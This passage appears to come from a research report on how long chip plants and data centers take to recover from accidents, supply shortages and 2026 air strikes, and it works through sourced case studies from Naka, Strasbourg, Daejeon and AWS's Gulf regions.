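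Exyte's totals are smaller than the sum of the stages because building can start before the design is complete. The two sets of construction figures are close for the United States and Europe, but Exyte's 13 months for Taiwan is far below CSET's average of 21. CSET covers three decades and plants of many sizes, while Exyte describes how builders work now, so construction in Taiwan may have become faster.

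Exyte blames the American delays on slow permits and on builders who don't work around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also treats regulation as a major cause and asks federal, state and local governments to speed up approvals. Published schedules can also be optimistic. TSMC's plant in Arizona ran a year late, according to TrendForce.

Replacing a few scanners at a leading plant in Taiwan could take about as long as putting up a new building. A scanner ordered late in 2026 might arrive in 2028 and then take months to install, while Exyte's total for a Taiwanese plant is 19 months. In the United States, the building would usually take longer than the scanners. An owner rebuilding on the same site might avoid some permits and reuse the power and water connections, but would first have to clear the wreckage. After losing a whole plant, the owner would have to wait for both the building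 and a complete set of tools, including the scanners.

Many tools are easier to get than an EUV scanner. Most layers of a chip need only older deep-ultraviolet machines, and ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced ones in 2026. A plant that lost a mix of tools could probably resume making older chips well before the newest ones.

### Inputs with few sources

A working plant can also stop for lack of materials. A few companies or regions dominate the supply of several materials, but past shortages have stopped less production than that concentration might suggest.

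Neon is the main gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet scanners, but EUV scanners don't need it to produce their light. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon before the Russian invasion in 2022, when its two main producers stopped work. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers kept producing by using stockpiles, recycled laser gas and neon from other countries. They were better prepared because many had learned to use less neon after an earlier price spike, which followed the fighting of 2014.

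Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, comes mostly from Japan, especially the grades for leading chips. It degrades within months, so it is hard to stockpile. A plant that switches to another company's resist has to adjust its process and test it again. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of EUV resist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers found other supplies, including resist from Belgium, and kept producing.

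Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made with high-purity quartz, then grow the crystals that become wafers. Most of the world's purest quartz comes from one district in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, and they began to reopen within weeks. Crucible makers and wafer makers hold their own stocks, so a short stoppage at a mine might not affect a chip plant for months.

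### Helium in the Gulf war of 2026

Chip plants use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive chemicals into tools and find leaks in vacuum chambers, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Because plants use it to find leaks, they need helium to restart as well as to run.

Most helium comes from natural gas, and Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025. Iranian strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex stopped Qatari production by March 2, 2026, though reports differ by a few days on when the strikes began. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for almost all of Qatar's helium, also nearly stopped.

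The damage to the complex caused a fairly small part of the helium shortage. Qatar said that its annual helium exports would fall by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Fourteen percent of Qatar's output is less than 5% of the world's, while the shutdown and the blocked strait together removed about a third of world supply. Most of the lost supply could therefore return long before the repairs ended, if the rest of the complex restarted and ships could leave.

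Helium supplies would not recover immediately after a disruption. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that the war stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, and that moving them back into position could take months. Liquid helium also gradually boils away, which limits storage time.

Buyers felt the shortage within weeks. Spot prices more than doubled by some accounts, though Tom's Hardware put the rise at 40% to 100%. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual amount and to pay a surcharge. The largest chipmakers were less worried. Jacobs reports in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, had several suppliers and adequate stocks, and that TSMC expected no significant effect in the short term.

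Taiwan came to depend more on Qatar for rare gases, which include helium, in the years before the war. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar, even though the shortages of 2022 had pushed it to look for more suppliers and produce some gases at home.

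Both countries found other sources quickly. By mid-July the United States was the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The market was still tight, and China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing didn't expect the trouble in the Middle East to end soon. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that the switch also replaced one dominant supplier with another.

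Chipmakers' orders suggest they expected to get through the helium shortage. SK hynix ordered $7.9 billion of EUV scanners on March 24, three weeks into the shortage, and ASML reported in July that its customers were speeding up their expansion plans. Small's explanation is that scarce helium goes to whoever will pay the most, and chipmakers can outbid almost anyone. A plant can also capture and purify some of its used helium, or switch to nitrogen or argon for jobs such as flushing pipes. Neither option works everywhere. Tom's Hardware reports that helium has no good substitute for cooling wafers, so a longer or deeper shortage could still have stopped some production.

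### Packaging and memory

After a wafer of AI processors is finished, each processor must still be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an AI accelerator. HBM consists of stacked memory chips wired together through tiny vertical holes. Advanced packaging joins the processor and several of these stacks on a common base, with connections far finer than those on an ordinary circuit board. TSMC does much of this packaging for Nvidia. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, make nearly all the HBM.

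The supply of accelerators depends on whichever is scarcest: processors, memory or packaging. If plants could make enough processors for a million accelerators a month but there was only enough memory for 700,000, the remaining processors would sit in storage. Which one is scarcest has changed over time. Packaging limited Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024, while TNW describes a memory shortage in 2026 severe enough to raise the price of consumer electronics.

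A packaging plant is easier to restore than a processor plant. Packaging patterns are much coarser, and the machine ASML first shipped for this market in 2025 uses light with a wavelength of 365 nanometers, the longest in ASML's product range. Finished processors also keep well in storage, so a stop in packaging would delay them but not spoil them. The industry could then work through the backlog if it had spare packaging lines.

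Memory plants are much more like processor plants, with similar clean rooms, months of work in progress and, for the newest chips, EUV scanners. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a memory maker and a processor maker that both lost scanners would wait in the same queue for replacements.

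## Fires and failures at data centers

Past accidents show how long data centers stay out of action. Among the best-documented are two cooling failures, which each stopped services for less than two days, and three fires, which stopped some services for five days to three months. All three fires began in batteries or other backup power equipment.

### How often data centers fail

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of the operators in Uptime Institute's 2025 survey had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. One in ten of those that had an outage, or about one in 20 of all operators surveyed, called their worst one serious or severe. Many operators run several sites, so the risk for any one building is lower.

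Power problems caused 45% of the most recent outages. No other cause, including cooling and fire, accounted for more than 14%. Only 96 people answered this question, so the true share for power could easily be 35% or 55%, and the fall from 54% a year earlier might be due to chance. The figures for cooling and fire are based on at most 13 answers each.

The survey is also anonymous, and people in different jobs may judge the same outage differently. Uptime Institute separately collects outages from news reports and social media, and found 122 in 2025. Most of these outages end within 12 hours. Uptime rates the accuracy of such reports as poor. The reports are skewed toward services with many users and may miss a fire in a building that hasn't opened yet. Major fires have become somewhat more common, partly because of lithium-ion batteries, though the number of data centers has also grown.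 The analysis doesn't focus on the new AI sites, since most opened only recently.

### Cooling failures in London and near Chicago

On July 19, 2022, during a heat wave that reached 40°C, several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed at once in a Google data center in London. Engineers received the first alert at 2:33 p.m. local time and switched the building off three and a half hours later to protect the machines. According to Google Cloud's incident report, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), the repair took about four hours from the shutdown. Restarting the cloud services took another 14 hours, partly because engineers had to start them in a careful order. The last few virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical servers, came back 35 hours after the shutdown.

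The building held about 35% of the virtual machines in one of the region's three availability zones, but the problems spread across the region. Engineers trying to steer internal traffic away from the damaged zone accidentally steered it away from all three. An old rule for placing data had also put copies of some customers' files in two storage clusters that went offline together. Those customers temporarily couldn't read their files, but the files weren't lost.

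Cold weather caused the other failure. CME Group runs some of the world's largest futures markets from CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the cooling system overloaded because staff and contractors didn't follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze. According to a CME statement in The Edge Singapore, the first repair attempts made the problem worse, and several chillers then failed.

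CyrusOne first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m. local time on November 27, 2025, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME's email announcing that trading had stopped, quoted by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), went out more than 16 hours later. Trading was down for over 10 hours. It opened normally again on Sunday, November 30, after CyrusOne had installed extra backup cooling (Insurance Journal, 2025).

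Two recent failures at Google sites lasted about as long. In July 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage drop led to a loss of cooling at a site in the Netherlands, and Google Cloud (2026) reports that some services were down for 14 hours and 55 minutes. In October, an external power disruption hit one of the London zones, and Google Cloud (2026) says it resolved the main effects in 6 hours and 8 minutes.

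### The Strasbourg fire

The French cloud company OVHcloud operated four data centers, SBG1 to SBG4, on one site in Strasbourg. Shortly after midnight on March 10, 2021, batteries and an uninterruptible power supply in separate rooms of SBG2 caught fire almost simultaneously. BEA-RI, the French state body that investigated the fire, had not determined its cause when it published *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). The report attributes the fire's spread to the building's design, a lack of automatic extinguishers, a limited water supply and the time it took to cut the electricity.

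Firefighters arrived at 12:59 a.m., but the site had electricity until 3:28, even though OVHcloud and the local grid company were both trying to shut it off. Firefighters can't work safely until the grid supply, generators and batteries are all off.

The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1. About 3.6 million websites were offline at the worst point, according to figures BEA-RI cites. OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021) reports that SBG3, right beside SBG2, survived and was operational again on March 18. Many of SBG3's servers still had soot in them, and more than 80 specialists cleaned up to 700 a day. The smoke-damaged servers in SBG1 were in worse condition. OVHcloud's founder said in Data Center Dynamics that their disks, processors and memory worked but they needed new motherboards. OVHcloud dismantled SBG1 and moved the servers it could save into other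 buildings.

By April 23, six weeks after the fire, OVHcloud had fully restored 113,000 of about 120,000 affected services, according to its *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasburgo* (2021). The company was unusually well placed to recover because it builds its own servers and had room for the replacements in other data centers. It released 2,000 servers from stock and doubled its factory's output to more than 3,000 a week. At that rate, it could replace the 14,046 burned servers in about five weeks. It also decided to rebuild SBG1, SBG2 and SBG4 to a new standard, which it expected to take many months.

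Some OVHcloud customers never got their data back. Data Center Dynamics reports that two companies had paid extra for backups, but OVHcloud kept them in the same data center as the originals. A French court awarded the companies €250,000 in total, and OVHcloud appealed.

### Two battery fires in South Korea

On October 15, 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a data center in Pangyo, south of Seoul, owned by SK C&C. The backup power equipment was in the same room as the batteries, so the servers lost both their main and backup power, according to Daum's *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*. The data center's tenants included Kakao, whose messaging app 90% of South Koreans use, and Naver, the country's largest search company.

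A fire at a data center in Pangyo disrupted both Kakao and Naver. Kakao took 127 hours and 33 minutes to restore its services, according to government figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*. Naver, which could run its services from other data centers, restored most of them within 20 minutes to 12 hours. Kakao also had a backup system elsewhere, but staff could authorize the switch to it only through servers in Pangyo, which had no power. The building was running again within a week, but Data Center Dynamics reported that it still had no backup power and could face further disruption for three more weeks.

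Three years later, South Korea's government recovered much more slowly from a fire at its data center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, workers were replacing batteries there when one ignited. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours, according to The Korea Times (2025). The state auditor later blamed two unlicensed subcontractors who had worked without safety measures, and said the data center had refused a fire safety inspection (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

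The fire destroyed 384 batteries and directly damaged 96 computer systems. Staff shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. Officials later raised the total of affected systems from 647 to 709. The air conditioning was working again within two days, but The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that after three weeks the government had restored only 357 systems. If the fire damaged only 96 systems, at least 256 of the 352 still down were undamaged.

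The last systems came back on December 30, after 95 days. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that three of them restarted at another government center in Daegu. The government had backups of the data for most of the damaged systems, but The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, a second set of machines ready to take over.

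One of the 96 was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. It had no backup, so the government lost all 858 terabytes. An interior ministry source quoted in BEST Magazine said G-Drive was too large to back up, though 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each would hold that much.

### What decided how long each outage lasted

| Case | Cause | Physical loss | Service recovery | Site recovery | Data lost |
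|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, July 2022 | Cooling failure in extreme heat | None reported | 18 hours for most services, 35 for the last | Cooling repaired about 4 hours after the shutdown | None reported |
| CME, Aurora, November 2025 | Cooling towers not drained before a freeze | Several chillers failed | More than 10 hours | Stable within three days | None reported |
| Kakao and Naver, Pangyo, October 2022 | Battery fire | Batteries | Over 5 days for Kakao, mostly 12 hours or less for Naver | Running within a week, without backup power | None reported |
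| OVHcloud, Strasbourg, March 2021 | Fire in batteries and a UPS, origin unknown | One building with 14,046 servers, and four rooms of another | 94% of services in six weeks | SBG3 in 8 days; SBG2 needed rebuilding | Some customers' data, total unpublished |
| Government, Daejeon, September 2025 | Battery fire during replacement work | 384 batteries, 96 systems damaged | Half of systems in 21 days, all in 95 | Air conditioning in two days; date of full repair unpublished | 858 terabytes |

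Outages were shortest when the servers stayed intact and the building stayed clean, and longest when there was a fire. But recovery could be slow even when servers were intact. Kakao's outage lasted five days because of a badly designed switchover, and hundreds of undamaged systems in Daejeon were off for weeks. In London, where nothing burned, restarting the software took more than three times as long as repairing the cooling.

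The two fires that permanently destroyed data, in Strasbourg and Daejeon, burned either the only copies or the backups along with the originals. Owners who had a copy in another building could recover their data however badly the first building burned. AI models are fairly easy to protect this way. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, so G-Drive could have held more than 400 of them.

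### How an attack would differ

Most accidents affect one site, so the owner can recover using other sites. Google had two more zones in London, and OVHcloud had 15 other data centers in Europe. The 2022 heat wave was a partial exception, because Oracle and a London hospital trust had outages on the same day as Google, according to Data Center Dynamics. But the weather cooled, and their equipment mostly needed repair rather than replacement. An enemy could destroy several sites at once, and the owners would then compete for the same transformers, chillers and repair crews.

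The owners in these cases could also repair their buildings without coming under attack. At Strasbourg, smoke in another battery room on March 19 did no further damage, but OVHcloud had to cut power to two buildings again and could not resume restoring services until March 22. An enemy could cause repeated delays like this by continuing to strike a site.

An attack could do less damage than these accidents did. A small drone might damage one corner of a building, while a fire can spread through all of it. An owner who expects an attack can also prepare in ways that the operators in Strasbourg and Daejeon did not.

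None of the five sites was a large AI campus. SBG2 was a 2-megawatt building, according to Data Center Dynamics, enough to power only about 17 of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt cabinets. The largest AI site in operation has about 500 times that capacity. A fire there might destroy only one of many halls, but that hall could hold far more computing power than OVHcloud lost in total.

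## Earthquakes, fires and power cuts at chip plants

Chip plants have taken from three days to more than six months to return to full production after accidents, and one plant seems never to have reopened. The size of the accident was a poor predictor of how long recovery took. TSMC had its tools running again three days after a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in 2024, while a memory maker in Japan needed about a month to recover from a 13-minute power cut in 2019.

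Most of the figures below come from companies' statements to their customers and investors. The figures for 1999, 2013 and the two Yokkaichi cases are the roughest. "No figure" means the number is missing or too uncertain to use.

| Accident | Damage | Output lost | First production | Full production | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, January 2019 | Faulty photoresist | Tens of thousands of wafers, by press estimates | Never stopped | Never stopped | About $550 million in sales, some of it only delayed |
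| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake; a few tools damaged | Some wafers, number unpublished | Same day | 3 days | NT$3 billion ($93 million) |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Earthquake | Some wafers, number unpublished | Within days | A few days | NT$5.3 billion ($161 million) |
| Renesas, Naka, February 2021 | Earthquake and power cut | No figure | 3 days | 8 days | No figure |
| Several companies, Hsinchu, September 1999 | Earthquake, then days without normal power | No figure | About a week | 2 to 4 weeks for most | No figure |
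| Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia), Yokkaichi, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | 6 exabytes of flash memory for its partner Western Digital alone | In stages | About a month | No figure |
| Kioxia, Yokkaichi and Kitakami, early 2022 | Contaminated material | About 7 exabytes for Western Digital alone | In stages | About a month | $203 million for Western Digital |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Power cut in a winter storm | 71,000 wafers | No figure | About 6 weeks | ₩300–400 billion (about $270–360 million) |
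| TSMC, Tainan, February 2016 | Earthquake | About 120,000 wafers delayed | Most tools in 3 days | Some deliveries up to 50 days late | About NT$2.5 billion |
| SK hynix, Wuxi, September 2013 | Fire | No figure | 3 days | 2 to 4 months | About $900 million, largely insured |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire; 23 tools affected | About 60 days of production, and a quarter of work in progress damaged | 29 days | 97 days | ¥23.9 billion (about $220 million) |
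| Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | Earthquake; building and tools damaged | No figure | 82 days | About 200 days | No figure |
| Asahi Kasei, Nobeoka, October 2020 | Fire; part of the building collapsed | The whole plant | None by February 2022 | None by February 2022 | ¥22.3 billion (about $210 million) |

The three slowest recoveries followed serious damage to a building or its clean room. Most plants that lost only power, or scrapped wafers without losing many tools, recovered within six weeks.

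The financial loss is a poor guide to recovery time. Renesas and Asahi Kasei reported almost the same loss from their fires, though one plant was back at full production in 97 days and the other was destroyed. Even a short stop can be expensive for a company that makes expensive chips, and the write-off for an old plant may be less than the cost of replacing it.

### The Naka fire of 2021

Renesas, a Japanese company whose chips go mainly into cars, has a plant at Naka, northeast of Tokyo. At 2:47 a.m. on March 19, 2021, a machine that plates wafers with copper caught fire there. The fire was out by 8:12. Renesas' *UPDATE 2* (2021) reported that the fire burned about 600 square meters, or 5% of the clean room, and 11 tools, or 2% of the total. The building seemed sound, but the fire also damaged the supplies of pure water and conditioned air.

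The fire reached only the lower of the production line's two floors, but Renesas still couldn't ship anything because its products had to pass through both, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). The company aimed to restart within a month.

Workers first cleaned soot from the floor, the space under it, the walls and the area above the ceiling, then replaced the ceiling's air filters. They also had to reinforce beams in the clean room. Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) reports that equipment makers, suppliers, construction firms and other companies sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help. The clean room was running again on April 9, three weeks after the fire.

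By day 11, inspectors had raised the count of affected tools from 11 to 23, or about 4% of the total, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). About three quarters of the half-made wafers were undamaged. Renesas expected to start shipping some of these about 60 days after the fire and to have shipments back to normal after about 100 days, if the replacement tools arrived by the end of April.

Renesas met its one-month target by restarting production on April 17, day 29, but the plant had just under 10% of its normal capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) says the company had secured 17 of the 23 replacement tools for April and expected another in May. It was still arranging delivery of one more, and could manage without the other four for a while because some of the new tools were faster than the old ones.

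Renesas now hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May. It missed that date because some replacement tools came late, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Fire at Automotive Semiconductor Factory*. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports that full production resumed on June 24, 97 days after the fire. Renesas expected shipments to customers to return to their old level only in the third week of July, four months after the fire.

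If capacity rose in a straight line from 10% on day 29 to 100% on day 97, the plant lost all of its output for 29 days and then an average of 45% for 68 days. That is about 60 days of production in total, not counting the damaged wafers. In May, Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021) forecast an operating loss of ¥23.9 billion, including scrapped stock and repairs.

Other plants made up some of the lost production. About two thirds of the products could in principle be made elsewhere, but a worldwide chip shortage had left little spare capacity. According to Evertiq's *Renesas to shift production from fire-hit Naka fab*, Renesas moved some work to its own plant in Ehime, in western Japan. By mid-April, Renesas expected replacement production from other plants to be larger and to come sooner than it had first expected.

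Two earthquakes had already stopped production at Naka before the fire. In March 2011, the great earthquake off northeastern Japan damaged the building and many tools. Carmakers and other companies sent up to about 2,500 people a day to help, but production didn't restart until June, and supply didn't fully recover until about the end of September. In February 2021, a month before the fire, a weaker earthquake cut the plant's power. Staff checked the clean room for two days and then restarted production in stages. SemiMedia reports that the plant was back at full capacity on February 21, eight days after the earthquake. Renesas had strengthened the plant since 2011, but the second earthquake also shook it much less, so the faster recovery can't all be due to better preparation.

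### The Nobeoka fire and what replaced the plant

Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) made chips that convert sound between analog and digital form at a plant in Nobeoka, in southern Japan. A fire started there on October 20, 2020, and burned for 82 hours. Part of the building collapsed on the second day.

AKM first expected to reopen the plant in about six months, but almost six months after the fire it was only about to start removing debris, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021). The fire probably began in a clean room, but the damage was too severe for AKM to find the cause. The company booked a loss of ¥22.3 billion for the year, according to ICIS's *Japan’s Asahi Kasei FY2020 net profit falls on weak materials business* (2021).

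AKM does not appear to have rebuilt the plant. In early 2022, it was dismantling the remains and had moved the staff to other jobs, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*. That February, it told Strata-gee, an electronics trade site, that it still hadn't decided whether to rebuild. That is the last clear statement, so AKM may have decided since.

Other chipmakers took over much of the production. Renesas agreed to make AKM's chips for cars, and AKM said it was working with several other unnamed companies. *AKM Fire Update* (Ted, 2022) reports that AKM replaced its old audio chips with new ones. AKM had samples of 13 new models ready in January 2022 and planned mass production for the third quarter, almost two years after the fire.

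Renesas planned to make AKM's chips at its Naka plant, but an unrelated fire there, five months after the one at Nobeoka, put that plant out of action too. This presumably delayed AKM's recovery. A backup plant helps only if it has spare capacity and is still running.

The age of a plant also affects whether its owner restores it. An earthquake in 2011 shook a Toshiba plant in Iwate with a peak acceleration of more than 80% of gravity. It displaced the steel roof frames, brought down ceilings and walls, and broke parts of furnaces and lithography tools. Toshiba (2025) says the damage forced it to give up an old line for small wafers and concentrate on restoring the newer one. An owner would have far more reason to restore a leading plant making AI processors, and its government would probably help pay.

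### Why Taiwan's plants recovered in days

The earthquake of April 3, 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC moved staff out of some plants and briefly stopped production. It told Fortune (2024) that 70% of its tools were working again within 10 hours, and that a small number of tools were damaged but no EUV scanners were. TrendForce reports that the recovery was complete before the end of the third day.

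Those figures are for tools only. TSMC also scrapped some of the wafers in the plants but hasn't published how many. Most of the cost came from scrap and lost materials. TSMC expected the cost to lower its gross margin for the quarter by half a percentage point, or about $104 million based on that quarter's sales. It later recorded a similar loss of NT$3 billion ($93 million).

TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. Its sales that quarter were $20.82 billion (TSMC, 2024), above its forecast of $19.6 to $20.4 billion. This is only weak evidence that it caught up, because TSMC made the forecast two weeks after the earthquake and had already allowed for the damage, and because demand for AI chips was rising fast.

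TSMC's plants in Hsinchu benefited from luck and distance. The earthquake was off the east coast, more than 100 kilometers away, and the power stayed on. In September 1999, an earthquake centered a similar distance from Hsinchu wrecked a major substation and cut power to northern Taiwan for days. The buildings in Hsinchu mostly held up well, but quartz parts broke in many furnaces, and most plants needed two weeks or more to recover.

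Taiwan had also spent 25 years preparing. The government tightened its building code after 1999, and chipmakers went further than the code because a building can survive an earthquake that ruins the equipment inside. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says it has kept improving how it anchors tools to the floor, the devices that isolate them from shaking, and its plans for salvaging tools and restarting production. It builds these improvements into new plants.

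Automatic stops limit the damage further. Strong shaking travels at 3 or 4 kilometers a second, so it takes about half a minute to cover 100 kilometers. Sensors near the epicenter can send a warning that reaches the plant before the strong shaking, and sensors in the plant can close gas valves and halt moving parts when the first weak tremors arrive. Staff then restart the plant, as they have done many times in drills and after real earthquakes.

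Two earthquakes of similar size struck southern Taiwan in February 2016 and January 2025, both fairly close to TSMC's plants in Tainan. After the first, TSMC had most tools running within three days, but the worst-affected plant delivered some wafers up to 50 days late. After the second, TSMC resumed normal production within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). This rough comparison suggests that preparation had improved, though it is hard to separate preparation from luck, and the shaking inside the plants may have differed.

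The 2025 earthquake released much less energy than the one in 2024 but cost TSMC more, at NT$5.3 billion. The earthquake and its aftershocks forced the company to scrap wafers, and TSMC (2025) warned that sales for the quarter would be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 to $25.8 billion. The loss was still only about 0.6% of a quarter's sales, and TSMC left its full-year forecast unchanged.

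### Power cuts and bad materials

A 13-minute power cut in June 2019 stopped all the memory plants at Yokkaichi, in central Japan, which Toshiba Memory ran with the American company Western Digital. The plants did not return to normal until about mid-July.

Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, had some warning before it lost power in the winter storm of February 2021, because the local utility told large customers to shut down so that homes could have the electricity. Samsung still lost production of about 71,000 wafers and took until the end of March to return to near-normal output. The Naka plant recovered from a power cut the same month in eight days. The Austin plant was without normal power for days, which probably explains some of the difference, but the published accounts don't explain all of it.

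Contaminated materials can do as much damage. In January 2019, TSMC found that a batch of photoresist from a supplier had contaminated wafers at one of its plants in Tainan. The tools were undamaged and the plant kept running, but TSMC scrapped so many wafers that it cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. It expected to make up some of those sales later. In early 2022, contaminated material spoiled flash memory at two Western Digital and Kioxia sites and disrupted production for about a month.

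The effect of such stops on AI depends on the plant's share of the market. If a plant making a tenth of the world's AI processors lost 60 days of production, as Naka did, the world would lose about 1.6% of a year's output. The loss would be smaller if the plant caught up later or other companies had finished processors in storage.

### How an attack on a chip plant would differ

Naka recovered in about three months with a lot of outside help. The 1,600 people who came each day worked for companies that the fire hadn't affected, and toolmakers could supply most of the damaged tools within about six weeks. As with data centers, such help would be scarcer if an enemy struck several plants at once. Foreign engineers might also be unable or unwilling to travel to a country at war.

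Earthquakes resemble a large attack more than fires do in that they affect many plants at once. TSMC's main plants in Taiwan are close enough together for one earthquake to shake most of them. But the earthquakes in 2024 and 2025 broke very little. After the 2025 earthquake, TSMC reported that its buildings had no structural damage and that water and power were working normally, according to Data Center Dynamics (2025). The recoveries show that TSMC can restart many intact plants quickly, but not how quickly it could repair many broken ones.

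No company has yet lost a leading plant full of EUV scanners, and this is the biggest gap in the record. Naka makes older kinds of chips and doesn't use EUV scanners. TSMC does, but the 2024 earthquake didn't damage them. A new scanner takes more than a year to arrive after it is ordered, so a plant that lost most of its scanners would take far longer to recover than Naka did, even if the building were ready in three months. The owner might shorten the wait by moving scanners from another plant, but production there would fall.

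Substitute plants are also scarcer for the most advanced chips. Renesas could make most of Naka's products elsewhere, and AKM found other companies to make its chips, though some customers waited more than a year. TSMC makes most of the world's leading processors. Before a rival could make them, engineers would have to adapt the designs to the rival's process and test them, which can take a year or more. TSMC could more easily move production to another of its own plants, if that plant used the same process and was still working.

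Not every attack would be worse than these accidents. An attack that only cut a plant's power might do no more harm than the storm in Texas. With minutes of warning, staff could make the tools safe and take shelter. Toolmakers might also put a leading plant's orders first, whereas Renesas had to ask for earlier deliveries and still received some tools late. But judging by Nobeoka, an owner that loses the building itself can't rely on its first estimate of when production will resume.

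## Air strikes on data centers in 2026

In 2026, Iranian air strikes damaged at least three Amazon data center sites in the Gulf, Russian strikes damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv, and Ukrainian strikes hit five in Russia. Some companies kept their services running from other buildings. Others permanently lost customers' data, and Amazon still hadn't fully restored its Gulf regions six months after the first strikes.

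Almost all the details about the strikes come from the companies that own the buildings or from the governments at war. When a company admits that it lost customers' data, it is probably telling the truth, since the admission can only hurt its business. A company's assurance that its equipment survived is weaker evidence, and so is an attacker's claim to have destroyed it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

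AWS has one cloud region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain. Iran began hitting them on March 1, when it struck Israel and several Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes AWS's early account of the damage. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and a drone strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places.

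After the first strike damaged one availability zone in the Bahrain region in March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS has said little about what happened to the second zone.

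AWS's UAE region kept running in part. On April 30, AWS said restoring it would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that the AWS status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted and that the company had suspended billing. AWS told customers to move whatever they could still reach to another region and restore the rest from backups elsewhere.

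On September 15, AWS admitted that some data could not be recovered. In Bahrain, customers had lost everything they stored only in that region and hadn't moved in time. In the UAE, they had lost whatever they stored only in one of the region's three zones. AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two zones, which the attacks had also affected. The company said it had examined all the damaged equipment and tried every option for restoring what remained in Bahrain. It doesn't appear to have published how much data or how many servers it lost.

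Customers permanently lost more in Bahrain, where the March drone only struck nearby, than in the UAE, where drones hit two sites directly. The number of zones affected probably matters more than how directly a drone hits any one of them. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". A customer there could have followed the usual advice to keep synchronously replicated copies in two zones and still lost both.

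The sites have recovered very slowly. When AWS made its admission, 198 days after the first strikes, it was still replacing equipment in the UAE. It promised an update on the UAE in the coming months, but none on Bahrain until early 2027, at least ten months after the first damage. By comparison, the government data center in Daejeon took 95 days to recover from its fire.

AWS hasn't explained why the work is taking so long. Simultaneous damage to buildings, power and equipment would slow any repair, and an owner may hesitate to install new servers where another attack is possible. A ceasefire was in effect by the end of April, but Help Net Security described the conflict as escalating in September and further attacks on AWS's sites in the region as likely.

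### Russia's strikes on data centers in Kyiv

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers regularly around the middle of September 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Earlier, a missile had destroyed a government backup site in Kyiv in February 2022, and a strike had damaged one of the city's main data centers in July 2026, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), a Russian-language chronology of the campaign.

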